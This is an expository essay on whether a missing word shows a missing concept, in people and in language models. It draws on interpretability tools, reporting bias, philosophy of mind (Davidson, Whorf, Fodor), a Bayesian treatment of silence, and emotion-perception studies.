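# Inferring what concepts a language model has from the words it does or does not use

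## Words, concepts and what a missing word can mean

A speaker who never uses a word for something may still have a concept of it. People often conclude otherwise, as popular writing does about whole cultures, and it is easy to make the same mistake after reading a batch of a language model's answers. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model that gives accurate hints about a smile but never writes the word "smile". A search of its answers for the word would find nothing, though anyone who read the hints could probably guess it.

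A concept is the ability to sort, remember and reason about things of one kind, whether or not the kind has a name. Someone who can pick the ripe melons out of a pile, remember which stall sold them and expect them to spoil first has a concept of ripe melons, even without a word for ripeness. The definition leaves out names because otherwise a missing word would mean a missing concept by definition, and there would be nothing to test.

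A word is a single established expression that the speakers of a language share. A language has a lexical gap when it has no word for something its speakers can describe in a phrase. English has many such gaps. For example, it has no separate words for a sister's husband and a spouse's brother, since "brother-in-law" covers both, but English speakers easily distinguish the two. *TFW*, a 2016 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, points out that most concepts have no name and that people manage with phrases.

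In the comments under that post, Jason Siegel, who teaches lexicography, distinguishes lexical gaps from semantic gaps, where the concept is missing. His example of a semantic gap is sushi for English speakers at the time of the American War of Independence. Another commenter replied that George Washington would have found raw fish with rice novel but not inconceivable. That seems right, because one sentence of description would have given him the concept. The line between a word and a phrase is not sharp either. A third commenter wondered whether "joy caused by the misfortune of others" would have counted as a word if English speakers had kept repeating it and never borrowed "schadenfreude".

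### Four ways for a word to be absent

"There is no word for it" can describe four quite different situations.

The language may have no word. That is a lexical gap, and it holds for the whole community of speakers at once.

A word may exist in the language but never occur in the text a model learned from. The model then has to learn the concept from descriptions of the thing, or go without it. This absence is easy to misjudge because developers usually train a model in stages. The word "smile" never appeared in the conversations that taught the hint-giving model its game. But Cywiński and colleagues built that model from Gemma 2 9B, a general-purpose Google model, and so common a word was very probably in Gemma's own training text.

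A common word may have no token of its own. A token is the unit of text, a word or part of one, that a language model reads and produces. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". This split doesn't show whether a model has the concept. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced what happens inside Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku when it reads the French word "contraire", which also takes up several tokens. Together, the pieces activate internal patterns for oppositeness that the model shares across languages. A missing token mostly causes problems for measurement, since a tool that ranks single tokens can never put "unhappiness" at the top of its list.

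Finally, the word may not appear in the sampled outputs. A hundred answers about cooking will probably not contain "spleen". This kind of absence is the easiest to observe but the weakest evidence, because it depends on the prompts and the number of samples as well as on the speaker. Bad arguments tend to draw conclusions from it about what the speaker could ever have learned.

### Why speakers leave out words they have

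Most reasons for a missing word are mundane. The topic may not have come up, or a phrase may have served as well, as "my sister's husband" does for "brother-in-law". The word may also have been suppressed, which means it was available but not produced because of training (in a model's case), an instruction, or context such as manners. Finally, the thing may have been too obvious to mention, and there are good counts for this last reason.

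Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use "reporting bias" for the mismatch between how the world is and how often people write about its parts. They took phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text, collected around 2006. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" occurred 369,000 times and "was on time" 24,000 times. Writers mentioned somebody's eyes about 390 times as often as somebody's spleen, though nearly everyone has both. They mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, though in one year of that period the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes.

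Part of the explanation is the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, under which speakers should be as informative as necessary and no more. People mention that a man has one leg, but not that he has two. They also write about what is interesting, so they mention murder more than breathing and leave out unusual but trivial things, like a scratch on the left bicep. The counts therefore reflect what writers expect readers to know and care about, and a low count for breathing doesn't mean that web authors understand it poorly.

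Sentences can imply facts that are too obvious to state. Gordon and Van Durme note that "both my legs hurt" presupposes that people normally have two legs, and that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that the speaker expected it to break. A learner could in principle infer a good deal of unstated knowledge from such sentences.

The evidence is mixed on whether a learner with only text actually recovers what people leave unstated. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains that likely events are scarce in text and unlikely ones overrepresented, which makes the two harder to tell apart. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colours of objects, a classic example of something people rarely state. Earlier work had found that small models amplify this reporting bias, but the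 very large models of the time, PaLM and GPT-3, overcame some of it from text alone.

People usually leave spatial relations out of image captions. Someone who photographs two pets writes "a cat and a dog", because "a cat left of a dog" would make the position seem important. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION-2B, a web-scale collection, describe a spatial relation that matches the image, while 3.2% contain the word "black". They then tested models trained on images with text, including OpenCLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo, on spatial relations, counting, negation and before-and-after. Open-source models whose training data had not specifically called for those skills averaged 54 points below people. Larger models and more captions did not close the gap, but asking annotators for the missing information helped.

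I don't think this proves that the models lacked a concept of "left of", because they may have had trouble matching the word to the picture.

Still, the words missing from the captions are fair evidence about which concepts a model has if it had little else to learn from, even though they aren't evidence about the people who wrote the captions.

### From text to the next token

Researchers who distrust words as evidence of a person's concepts can set tasks that need no words, and with a language model they can also examine its computation.

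A language model first replaces each token with an identifying number. Keller and Eisenmann give 359, 71 and 66291 for the three tokens in "unhappiness". The model then uses each number to look up a vector, a long list of numbers learned during training. At this point, a token has the same vector wherever it occurs.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, one part, called attention, copies information between positions in the text, and another part processes the information at each position. The vector for "bat" may start with components for both the animal and the sport, and lose the animal components if "baseball" appeared earlier. The numbers a model computes internally while processing text are called its activations.

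After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. In the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, this step converts 1,600 numbers into 50,257 scores. The program picks a token, usually one of the more probable ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A language model handles words only at its input and output. In between, it computes with vectors, and its design doesn't require a vector to correspond to any word in its vocabulary.

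### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property from activations. To look for a concept of animals, they would run many sentences through the model, some about animals and some not, save the activations from one layer, fit a formula that separates the two groups, and test it on new sentences. A linear probe uses a weighted sum, w·x + b, where x is the vector of activations and training sets the weights w and the constant b. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), researchers used probes heavily between 2016 and 2019 to test whether activations encoded properties such as syntactic categories or sentence length.

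A successful probe shows that the information is available but not that the model uses it, a distinction that *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats as well established. A probe can also fail when the information is present, because a linear probe can miss information that a more flexible one finds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites a case in which a non-linear probe recovered syntactic structure more accurately in several languages.

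The logit lens takes the conversion that a model normally applies after its last layer and applies it to an earlier one, which gives a ranking of output tokens partway through the computation. It needs no training. In GPT-2, the earliest layers often give nonsense, later ones give words of roughly the right sort, and the ranking then settles towards the final choice. A variant, the tuned lens, adds a correction for each layer. Both methods rank single tokens from the model's vocabulary, so they work much better for "smile", which is one token, than for a concept that takes a phrase to express.

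A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations into many separate features, few of them active at once. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, another Anthropic model. Each one approximates the vector of activations x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction for one feature, b is a constant, and each f is the strength of its feature on the current token. Training penalises both the error in the approximation and the total strength of the features, and the second penalty pushes most of the f's to zero. Researchers then look at the passages where a feature is strongest and give it a label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". Because the label comes afterwards, the method can in principle find something that has no name.

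A sparse autoencoder doesn't find every concept a model has learned. Anthropic's *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024) describes the features found in that work as a small subset of the model's concepts. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that sparse autoencoders do not consistently beat simple linear methods at detecting a chosen property. So if no feature matches a concept, the autoencoder may have missed it.

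In steering, researchers add a direction to a model's activations and see how the output changes. The direction may come from a probe or a sparse autoencoder. When Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. This is evidence that the feature influences what the model writes. A probe or the logit lens alone cannot provide such evidence.

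### In the repertoire, active, or affecting the output

With these tools, researchers can ask three separate questions about a concept: whether it is in the repertoire (all the concepts that a person or model can use), whether it is active (represented and in use on a given occasion), and whether it affects the output.

Nearly everything in a repertoire is inactive at any given moment. The largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features. Some 65% of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Of the roughly 12 million that were, fewer than 300 were active on an average token, or less than one in 30,000. Features don't correspond one-to-one with concepts, so this ratio is only a rough guide to how little a single moment can show about which concepts a model has.

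Information can also be present in the activations without appearing in the answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models roughly 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or whom someone married, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a linear probe to judge from the activations whether a proposed answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, even though the model had not produced the correct answer in any of its 1,000 attempts.

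The researchers had to add the right answer to the candidates themselves, and the probe worked on activations from a model that was reading that answer, which is closer to recognising a name than to recalling one. The result still shows that, at least for some questions, even a thousand samples can be a poor guide to the information a model holds.

A concept can determine a model's answer without being named. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an incomplete sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". Neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word "Texas". Inside the model, they found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which in turn promoted "Austin". To test whether the Texas features affected the answer, they inhibited those features and activated features for California instead. The model then answered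 "Sacramento".

The researchers also found a shortcut to the answer that ran alongside the intermediate step. They report that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes. For this sentence, though, the swap is strong evidence, because changing the state inside the model changed the city it named.

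## Arguments about whether a concept needs a word

The Texas experiment required changing a model's activations. Philosophers who ask whether thought needs language have mostly had only behaviour as evidence, and much of their argument has been about dogs.

### Davidson on the dog and the oak tree

The philosopher Donald Davidson made perhaps the strongest modern case that thought depends on language, in *Thought and talk* (1975) and again in *Rational animals* (1982). He argued that a creature cannot have thoughts unless it can interpret what someone else says. Thoughts here are beliefs, desires, intentions and similar states, which people usually report with a clause such as "that it is raining".

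He took his main example from another philosopher, Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and goes up a maple. The dog doesn't see this, so it paws at the oak and barks into its branches. Malcolm thought an onlooker would be right to say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak.

Davidson asked exactly which belief the dog has. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, so does the dog believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? In a person these are two beliefs, because someone could know which tree the cat climbed without knowing its age. A person can also tell us which description fits what they believe. It is hard to think of anything the dog could do that would show which one it believes.

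Davidson then asked whether a dog can think of something as a tree at all. That would seem to require other beliefs about trees, for example that they grow, need water and can burn. He didn't think there was a fixed list of required beliefs, but he saw no reason to call the dog's belief one about a tree unless the dog had a good many beliefs like these.

The earlier essay raises a related difficulty about actions. A belief and a desire explain an action together, so different pairs can explain the same action. Davidson imagines a man pulling on both ends of a piece of cord. He probably wants to break it, but he could be struggling against himself and trying to move it in two directions. If he talks, we have far more evidence of what he believes and wants.

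The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* collects the main replies. David Armstrong pointed out that when we say what the dog believes, we usually mean to identify the cat and the tree, and leave open how the dog thinks of them. He and others added that experiments on what an animal can tell apart could narrow down how it thinks of them, for instance by testing whether the dog behaves the same way when the cat climbs a telegraph pole. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected to the demand for background beliefs on the grounds that no two people share all their beliefs about trees either, so a strict version of the demand would imply that two people never have beliefs about the same thing. Davidson can answer that he never asked for a complete match, but then he has no clear way to say how many beliefs are enough, or why a dog must have too few.

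He didn't think these considerations settled the matter. In his words, they suggest only that "there probably can't be much thought without language".

### Surprise and the concept of belief

Davidson made a more ambitious argument. Its premises are that having a belief requires having the concept of belief, and that having that concept requires language.

Davidson used surprise to connect having beliefs with having the concept of belief. A woman believes there is a coin in her pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing. Davidson argued that to be surprised, she has to notice the contrast between what she believed and what she believes now, which means having a belief about a belief. Just losing one belief and gaining another isn't enough. He thought that anyone with a general stock of beliefs must be able to be surprised in this way.

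The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simpler account of surprise by Peter Carruthers. Something in the woman's head detects the conflict between "there is a coin in the pocket" and "there is no coin in the pocket". This sets off a reaction in which her eyes widen, her alertness rises and her attention turns to the pocket. On this account, being surprised is being aware of that reaction, and none of this requires her to think about her own beliefs. Davidson distinguished being startled from being surprised, so he could reply that she was merely startled. But he would then need a reason other than the coin example to think that every creature with beliefs is capable of the richer kind of surprise.

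To connect the concept of belief with language, Davidson argued that because beliefs can be wrong, the concept of belief includes the idea of a world independent of what anyone thinks. He compared a solitary creature to a person bolted to the ground, who can see in which direction an object lies but cannot work out how far away it is. Two creatures that respond to the same object and talk to each other effectively have a second line of sight. He needed to show that this is the only way a creature could get the idea of an objective world, but he wrote, "I confess I do not know how to show this."

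Robert Lurz attacked the same step. Comparing one's own beliefs with another creature's requires attributing beliefs to it, and people often do that with dogs just by watching them. If beliefs can be attributed from behaviour alone, an animal might in principle attribute them too, even if Davidson is right that people are not justified in doing so with dogs.

*Davidson on Believers* finds that the meaning of "concept of belief" shifts between the premises. If the phrase keeps one meaning throughout, the argument has a false premise, and if the meaning changes, the conclusion doesn't follow. The phrase might mean only a sensitivity to one's own mistakes, which believers may well need, but it is doubtful that this requires language. If it instead means an explicit understanding of truth and error, language may be necessary, but it is doubtful that every believer has that understanding.

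Even if the argument succeeded, it would imply very little about a single missing word. Davidson saw no reason "to maintain that what we can't say we can't think", and *Thought and talk* allows for thoughts that no words express. He requires that a creature have language and be able to express many thoughts, and an English speaker with no word for a sister's husband easily meets that condition. Whether a language model interprets anyone in Davidson's sense is a separate question, which gaps in its vocabulary would not answer. Davidson declined to decide whether computers could be rational.

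He also accepted that a creature without thoughts, as he defined them, could tell colours and shapes apart, learn, and respond to new things as it had responded to similar things before. Those abilities are much of what a creature needs to sort and remember things of one kind. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how much a creature must be able to do before we say it has a concept.

### Linguistic determinism

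Inferring a missing concept from a missing word requires a claim about particular words. Linguistic determinism provides one, since it holds that the language people speak determines which thoughts they can have.

People usually attribute this view to the American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf. In a passage that Lupyan and Zettersten quote in *Does vocabulary help structure the mind?*, he wrote that the world reaches us as "a kaleidoscopic flux of impressions" and that our minds organise it largely through language. The word "largely" makes it uncertain whether he held the view. Neither Whorf nor his teacher, Edward Sapir, stated a formal hypothesis, and later writers separated a strong version from a weak one.

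Determinists argue that people cannot think in terms of a division that their language doesn't make. Their reasoning is roughly that nature does not come divided into categories, different languages divide it differently, and children learn the divisions that their language makes.

The argument's starting point is more plausible than it may seem, since even "tree" has a somewhat arbitrary boundary. Lupyan and Zettersten cite a US National Park Service definition that says a tree is generally over 20 feet tall, with a trunk more than 2 inches thick at a height of 4.5 feet. Languages also differ in their words for things that everyone does, such as eating and carrying. But the conclusion follows only if language is the only source of categories, which the argument doesn't show. People can also learn categories by looking at things, by handling them or from a description. The psychologists Roger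 Brown and Eric Lenneberg pointed out that English speakers who lack separate words for kinds of snow still talk about "good-packing" and "bad-packing" snow.

Lenneberg also pointed out that Whorf's evidence consisted mainly of differences between languages, which Whorf treated as signs of differences in thought. To test whether language affects thought, researchers need a measure of thought that isn't just more language. In his best-known case, Whorf argued that speakers of Hopi, a Native American language, do not treat time as a series of countable units, but the linguist Ekkehart Malotki later documented units of time, calendars and much other time-keeping among them.

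Davidson also objected to this sort of claim in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). Whorf held that Hopi and English were too different to be matched up, yet he used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean. If his explanation succeeds, English speakers can grasp the supposedly foreign idea without having a word for it.

The weaker thesis, that language influences thought, is too easily true. Khalidi (2023), in *Language-Thought Processes*, discusses a challenge from Paul Bloom and Frank Keil, who noted that language influences thought whenever one person tells another something. A version worth testing has to specify which thoughts a language makes easier, and how. Khalidi favours a formulation based on Carruthers, in which language makes some thoughts more likely and more accessible without making others impossible.

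### Fodor on learning a word

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor argued that people can learn a word only for something they can already represent, which is almost the reverse of linguistic determinism.

A child learning the word "kettle" hears people use it, guesses what it applies to, and checks her guess against further uses. She has learned the word once her guess picks out kettles. But to make that guess, she must already be able to represent kettles, so learning the word cannot be what gave her that ability. Since she also has to make her guesses in some medium before she knows any English, Fodor concluded that people think in an inner language they never had to learn.

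The usual reply is that the learner could build the guess from simpler concepts, much as George Washington could have grasped sushi from a description. In that case, Fodor's argument shows only that a learner needs the parts of a concept. Fodor answered that most ordinary words have no definition in simpler terms. "Kill", for example, does not mean quite the same as "cause to die". But if the concept of a kettle has no parts, and nobody can learn it by guessing, then it must be innate, and so must the concept of a carburettor. Many philosophers take this result as a sign that one of the premises is wrong.

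The premise that all such learning consists of making and checking guesses may well be false. Lupyan and Zettersten recall the psychologist William James's account of learning to tell claret from burgundy. At first the drinker links each wine's name with a table, a meal and other details of the occasion. After many occasions, these details drop out and each flavour brings to mind only its name. James thought that the names help the drinker distinguish the flavours because they differ much more than the flavours do. On this account, the drinker never has to guess at a definition of claret.

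Training a language model is another awkward case for Fodor. Training starts with numbers set more or less at random and adjusts them slightly after each batch of text. A defender of Fodor can say that the model's design already determined everything it could ever represent. That may be true, but it only shows that the untrained model could acquire these abilities, which is much less than having them.

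Lupyan and Zettersten also question where some concepts would come from before a child learns the words for them. A child could get some idea of trees by looking at them, but it is less clear how she would get the ideas behind "meanwhile", "lucky" or "opinion". They doubt that a general, inborn sense of time or cause would be specific enough, though they accept that a child with no notion of time could hardly learn "meanwhile".

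If Fodor were right about every word, people would always be able to represent a thing before learning its name, so a speaker who had not learned the name might still have the concept. For any words that Lupyan and Zettersten are right about, however, the word's absence could be evidence that the speaker lacks the concept.

### How a word can help

An intermediate view is that words help to form, stabilise or combine some concepts but are not needed for others. This view dates back at least to Vygotsky (1934), who held in *Thinking and Speech* that a child's speech and thinking start out separate and become connected later.

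The philosopher Andy Clark compared the way words can build up thoughts to the way mangroves build islands. A mangrove can take root in shallow water and trap floating soil and debris until land forms around it, although people who see a tree on an island assume that the island was there first. Lupyan and Zettersten, who cite the comparison, think words do this more often than people suppose.

A word can help form a concept by grouping things that a learner might otherwise have kept apart. English speakers say that a plate is on a table, a painting is on a wall and a handle is on a door. A person could notice what these have in common without English, but anyone who learns to use "on" properly has to notice it. The same goes for any distinction that a language names. Some people learn distinctions that have no name, but a common word leads nearly everyone to learn the distinction it names.

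Names also make concepts easier to remember. Khalidi reports an example from Earl Hunt and Franca Agnoli about surfers in southern California, who call certain waves "hollow" and others "flat". Other people can presumably see and remember the difference, but they have to keep a description in mind. The surfers have the label in long-term memory, which leaves more short-term memory for the next wave. A short label should also make a concept easier to combine with others. Someone who knows the word "mortgage" can think about second mortgages and mortgage fraud without recalling the terms of the loan each time.

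The main objection to the middle position is that if speakers get a concept from its word, it is unclear where the person who invented the word got the concept. Perhaps the first users had only a rough idea, and the word became more precise as other people used and corrected it. Lupyan and Zettersten similarly answer that words create some of their own structure, but they acknowledge that researchers still have to work out how and when this happens.

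Evidence from the brain limits the middle position. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews evidence of a double dissociation between language and thought, meaning that each can be impaired while the other is spared. This is strong evidence against the idea that people do all their thinking in words. It bears less on how they learned their concepts, since someone could learn what a mortgage is through language and later reason about mortgages without language.

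A missing word should be stronger evidence of a missing concept in some cases than in others. A person can learn about trees, ripeness or smiles by looking, so the lack of a name for one of these is weak evidence that the concept is missing. It is less certain that a person can learn concepts such as "meanwhile" or exact large numbers without words.

### The "no word for X" mistake

Linguists regularly come across claims that some language has no word for an ordinary thing, and that its speakers therefore don't understand it. Language Log keeps an archive of them, and its author Mark Liberman calls the underlying idea "deeply wrong". *No word for X*, a collection of posts by the linguist Arnold Zwicky, includes discussions of whether Japanese has a word for hot flashes, French for yearning, and Arabic for bluff.

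It often isn't clear what counts as a word in claims about whether a language has a word for something. Zwicky suggests reading "word for X" as an "ordinary-language fixed expression of some currency". This includes set phrases, so "hot flash" counts despite the space. It excludes technical terms, phrases made up on the spot, and words that only one family uses. Under this definition, English has no word that covers both nieces and nephews, and no separate everyday words for male and female cousins. These gaps are much like the lack of separate words for the different kinds of brother-in-law.

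The mistake, then, is to treat the lack of a fixed expression as the lack of any expression, when a phrase will usually do.

The linguist Geoffrey Pullum made a similar point about the opposite claim, that Arctic peoples have a great many words for snow. As Lupyan and Zettersten recount, he argued that this would be unremarkable even if it were true, since horse breeders have many names for horses and botanists have many for leaf shapes. They object that he never considered whether the names help newcomers learn the categories. Their objection is reasonable, but it doesn't justify inferring that someone who lacks a word also lacks the concept. A gardener who doesn't know the botanists' terms can still tell leaves apart, even if the terms may help students see their shapes.

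Speakers who lack a word for a concept sometimes use an existing word for it. A comment on Language Log quotes Richard Chenevix Trench, a nineteenth-century archbishop of Dublin, who was dismayed that any language should have a word for pleasure in other people's misfortunes, and took the word as proof that such pleasure existed. But he notes in a footnote that Cicero, who had no such word in Latin, gave that meaning to "malevolentia", which normally meant something broader. Cicero clearly had the concept, but a search of his works for an established Latin word for it would not have shown this.

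### Milton and originality

The historian Quentin Skinner gave a similar example in *The Idea of a Cultural Lexicon* (1979), a critique of Raymond Williams's attempt to trace social ideas through the history of keywords. John Milton cared about being original, and he announced at the start of *Paradise Lost* that the poem would pursue "things unattempted yet in prose or rhyme". But the word "originality" only entered English well after his death, so a historian who dated the concept by the word would wrongly conclude that Milton lacked the concept.

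Milton's phrase is good evidence that he had the concept of originality because he uses the concept in it. He distinguishes subjects that other writers have attempted from those they haven't, and he takes pride in choosing one they haven't. A poet who had merely written something new would be weaker evidence, since people can be original without having the concept of originality.

Skinner regarded the development of a shared vocabulary as the surest sign that a society has become conscious of a concept and can discuss it consistently. The presence of a word is therefore stronger evidence that a community has a concept than the absence of a word is that it lacks one. A community that has a settled word and argues about its use very probably has the concept. Some members may also have a concept their community has no word for, though it is less likely that they all do or that they discuss it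 often.

### How much a missing word should count

All this suggests treating a missing word as evidence that can be strong or weak. Bayes' theorem gives a way to say how strong:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(silence given concept) / P(silence given no concept)

The prior odds are the probability that the speaker has the concept divided by the probability that the speaker lacks it, both judged before anyone looks at the sample. "Silence" means that the word never appears in the sample. How far silence lowers these odds depends on how much more often it would occur without the concept than with it.

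If a language has no word for a concept, its speakers won't use one whether or not they have the concept, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The "no word for X" mistake is to treat this silence as evidence that a speaker lacks the concept. The missing word may still be evidence about the whole community, as Skinner's remark implies, but observing more speakers who don't use it adds nothing.

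This example uses invented numbers and a word that does exist. Suppose a language model is as likely as not to have some concept, so the prior odds are 1. An observer gives it ten prompts. If the model has the concept, it has a 30% chance of using the word each time, independently of the other prompts. If it lacks the concept, it never uses the word. The word does not appear in any of the ten responses.

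P(silence given concept) = 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028

posterior odds = 1 × 0.028 / 1 ≈ 0.028

probability of the concept = 0.028 / 1.028 ≈ 3%

On these assumptions, ten answers without the word are strong evidence that the model lacks the concept. But suppose that, if the model has the concept, there is also a 20% chance that something suppresses the word in every answer. All ten answers are then certain to lack the word in that 20% of cases, and still have a 2.8% chance of lacking it in the other 80%.

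P(silence given concept) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.028 ≈ 0.223

probability of the concept = 0.223 / 1.223 ≈ 18%

The possibility of suppression has made the concept more than six times as likely. The obvious response is to try more prompts, but that soon stops helping:

| Silent prompts | Probability of the concept, no suppression | Probability of the concept, 20% chance of suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 25% |
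| 10 | 3% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 17% |
| No limit | 0% | 17% |

More prompts can rule out bad luck but not suppression. A model that was free to use the word would eventually do so, but one that always withholds it gives the same result on the thousandth prompt as on the first. The probability that the model has the concept therefore can never fall below 0.2 / 1.2, or about 17%.

The result also depends on the other assumptions. If the model would use the word in only 3% of answers, as it might with "spleen" in answers about cooking, ten answers without the word leave a 42% probability that it has the concept, even without suppression. The prompts may also not be independent. A model that always uses a phrase instead of the word will do so in all ten answers, which has the same effect as suppression. Even odds are also often the wrong prior. If 99 out of 100 comparable speakers have the concept,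 ten answers without the word at the original 30% rate still leave the probability at about 74%.

The observer needs a test that doesn't depend on the word, either to get below the 17% or to find out that the model has the concept. Suppose the model also takes a sorting task. Models with the concept pass it 90% of the time, even when they withhold the word, and models without it pass 10% of the time by luck. A single pass multiplies the odds that the model has the concept by nine, raising the probability from 18% to 67%.

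## People who lack a word and still draw the distinction

Psychologists compare how people whose language has a word and people whose language lacks it perform on sorting and matching tasks. The people without the word can usually do the task. Researchers agree less about what this shows about their concepts, and in some cases, mostly involving colour, having a word does seem to affect performance.

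### Disgust and anger in Yucatec Maya

Yucatec Maya, a language of southern Mexico, has no separate words for disgust and anger. In *Categorical perception of emotional facial expressions does not require lexical categories*, Sauter, Le Guen and Haun (2011) asked native speakers of Yucatec Maya and speakers of German to name facial expressions freely. The German speakers used different words for disgust and anger, and the Maya speakers did not.

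The main test used blended faces. To make them, researchers mix a photograph of one emotion with a photograph of another in equal steps. A participant sees one blend, which disappears and then returns next to a neighbouring blend, and the participant picks the one they saw before. People are usually better at this when the pair crosses the boundary between the two emotions, an effect called categorical perception. If they saw the blends as one smooth series, every pair of neighbours would be about equally hard.

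In *Pre-verbal infants perceive emotional facial expressions categorically*, Cong, Junge and colleagues (2018) gave 33 Amsterdam students a task of this kind, using blends of happiness and fear. With photographs of one woman, the students chose correctly 77% of the time when the two faces were on opposite sides of the boundary between the emotions, and 65% of the time when they were on the same side. They were also about a fifth of a second faster when the faces were on opposite sides. The effect did not appear with photographs of a second woman, probably because people disagreed about where her happiness turned into fear. So when a group shows no categorical perception, the photographs may be the reason.

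The Maya speakers were better at pairs that crossed the boundary between disgust and anger. Their advantage was about as large as the German speakers', and about as large as their own advantage for pairs of emotions that Maya does name separately.

Researchers normally find the boundary between two emotions by asking people to label each blend and looking for the point where most of them switch words. Maya speakers don't have separate words for disgust and anger, so the boundary has to be set another way. But a boundary in the wrong place for the Maya speakers should have made their effect smaller, so this problem doesn't explain the result. A more serious limit is that the test can miss a small influence of vocabulary, although it does rule out the idea that people need two words to see two kinds of face.

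### Infants who have no emotion words yet

Cong and colleagues also tested 34 Dutch infants about seven months old. They showed each infant a face until the infant lost interest, then showed that face next to a new one. Infants tend to look longer at something new, so a longer look at the new face suggests that they can tell the two apart.

Half of the infants first saw a mostly fearful blend. They then looked longer at a new face from the happy side of the boundary, but not at an equally different face from the fearful side. The other half first saw a mostly happy blend and showed no preference for either kind of new face.

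Cong and colleagues take this as evidence of categorical perception before language, but the evidence is fairly weak. The effect appeared in only one group of 17 infants, and an earlier study that they set out to replicate had found it only in the other condition, after happy faces. The estimates for the two kinds of pair also overlap. Infants spent an estimated 51% to 67% of their looking time on the new face when the pair crossed the boundary, and 43% to 60% when both faces were on the fearful side.

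Fear and happiness are also easy to tell apart, since one is unpleasant and the other pleasant. An infant could notice that difference without being able to tell disgust from anger, which are both unpleasant.

### Himba speakers sorting faces

Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014), in *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, reached a much less universalist conclusion. They tested 54 Himba people from two remote villages in north-western Namibia and 67 visitors to a science museum in Boston. Everyone received 36 photographs of six people, each posing anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral face. Half of each group sorted the photographs freely, after being told that everyone in a pile should be feeling the same thing. The other half heard words for the six categories before and while they sorted.

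In the free sort, the Americans mostly kept smiling, scowling, wide-eyed and neutral faces apart. The Himba participants separated the smiling and the wide-eyed faces but mixed scowls, pouts and wrinkled noses. On a measure of how far each person's piles kept to a single posed emotion, the Himba averaged 50% and the Americans 67%. The Himba tended to describe their piles as actions, such as laughing or looking at something. They used fewer than one emotion word each on average, while the Americans used more than four.

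This is good evidence against the view that everyone spontaneously reads the same six emotions from a face. But it doesn't test what happens when a word is missing, because the Himba dialect has words for all six categories. Participants who had just heard those words still did not sort the faces into six clean piles. Across both cultures, hearing the words raised the consistency score only from about 54% to 59%, a difference that could be due to chance.

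In the free sort, American visitors to a Boston museum put wrinkled noses and pouts together, though English has ordinary words for both disgust and sadness. Those who had heard the words separated the two expressions, but those who had not surely had a concept of disgust too. Free sorting shows which groups people choose to make. They may have other concepts that were not active when they made the piles, and the same may be true of the Himba participants.

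### Whether telling faces apart takes a concept

The Maya result could lead to the opposite mistake, because people might pass the matching task without having two concepts. Sauter (2018), in *Is there a role for language in emotion perception?*, treats words, concepts and perception as separate levels and warns against drawing conclusions about one from another. By that standard, the matching task is evidence about perception, since it requires a person to see a difference and remember it briefly. Passing it doesn't show that they expect a disgusted man to push his plate away and an angry one to shout at the cook.

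Lindquist and Gendron (2013) argue in *What's in a Word?* that instances of anger have so little in common that only the shared word "anger" groups them into a category. People frown at a colleague, seethe quietly at an insult and smile at a misbehaving child, and all of these can be anger.

They support this with two patients who had semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what words and things mean. Both patients could match emotional faces by their features. But when they sorted the faces freely, they made pleasant, unpleasant and neutral piles, and did not separate anger, fear and disgust.

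These patients are a strong reason not to equate matching with having a concept. They are weaker evidence that the concept depends on the word, because they have lost more than words and can no longer identify situations in which someone might be angry. A Yucatec Maya speaker, by contrast, lacks a pair of words but presumably still knows about insults and rotten food.

Sauter also objects that the patients sorted the faces into only three or four piles, so they had to put some different emotions together. Healthy people made an average of 7.8 piles, and theirs didn't match the six intended emotions either. Sauter also discusses LEW, a stroke patient who had trouble naming things. LEW did about as well as other people at picking the odd face out and at judging whether two faces were the same, but sorted faces into unusual piles. The original researchers concluded that people can judge similarity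 without language but need it for categories. Sauter considers this possible but hard to establish from a single patient.

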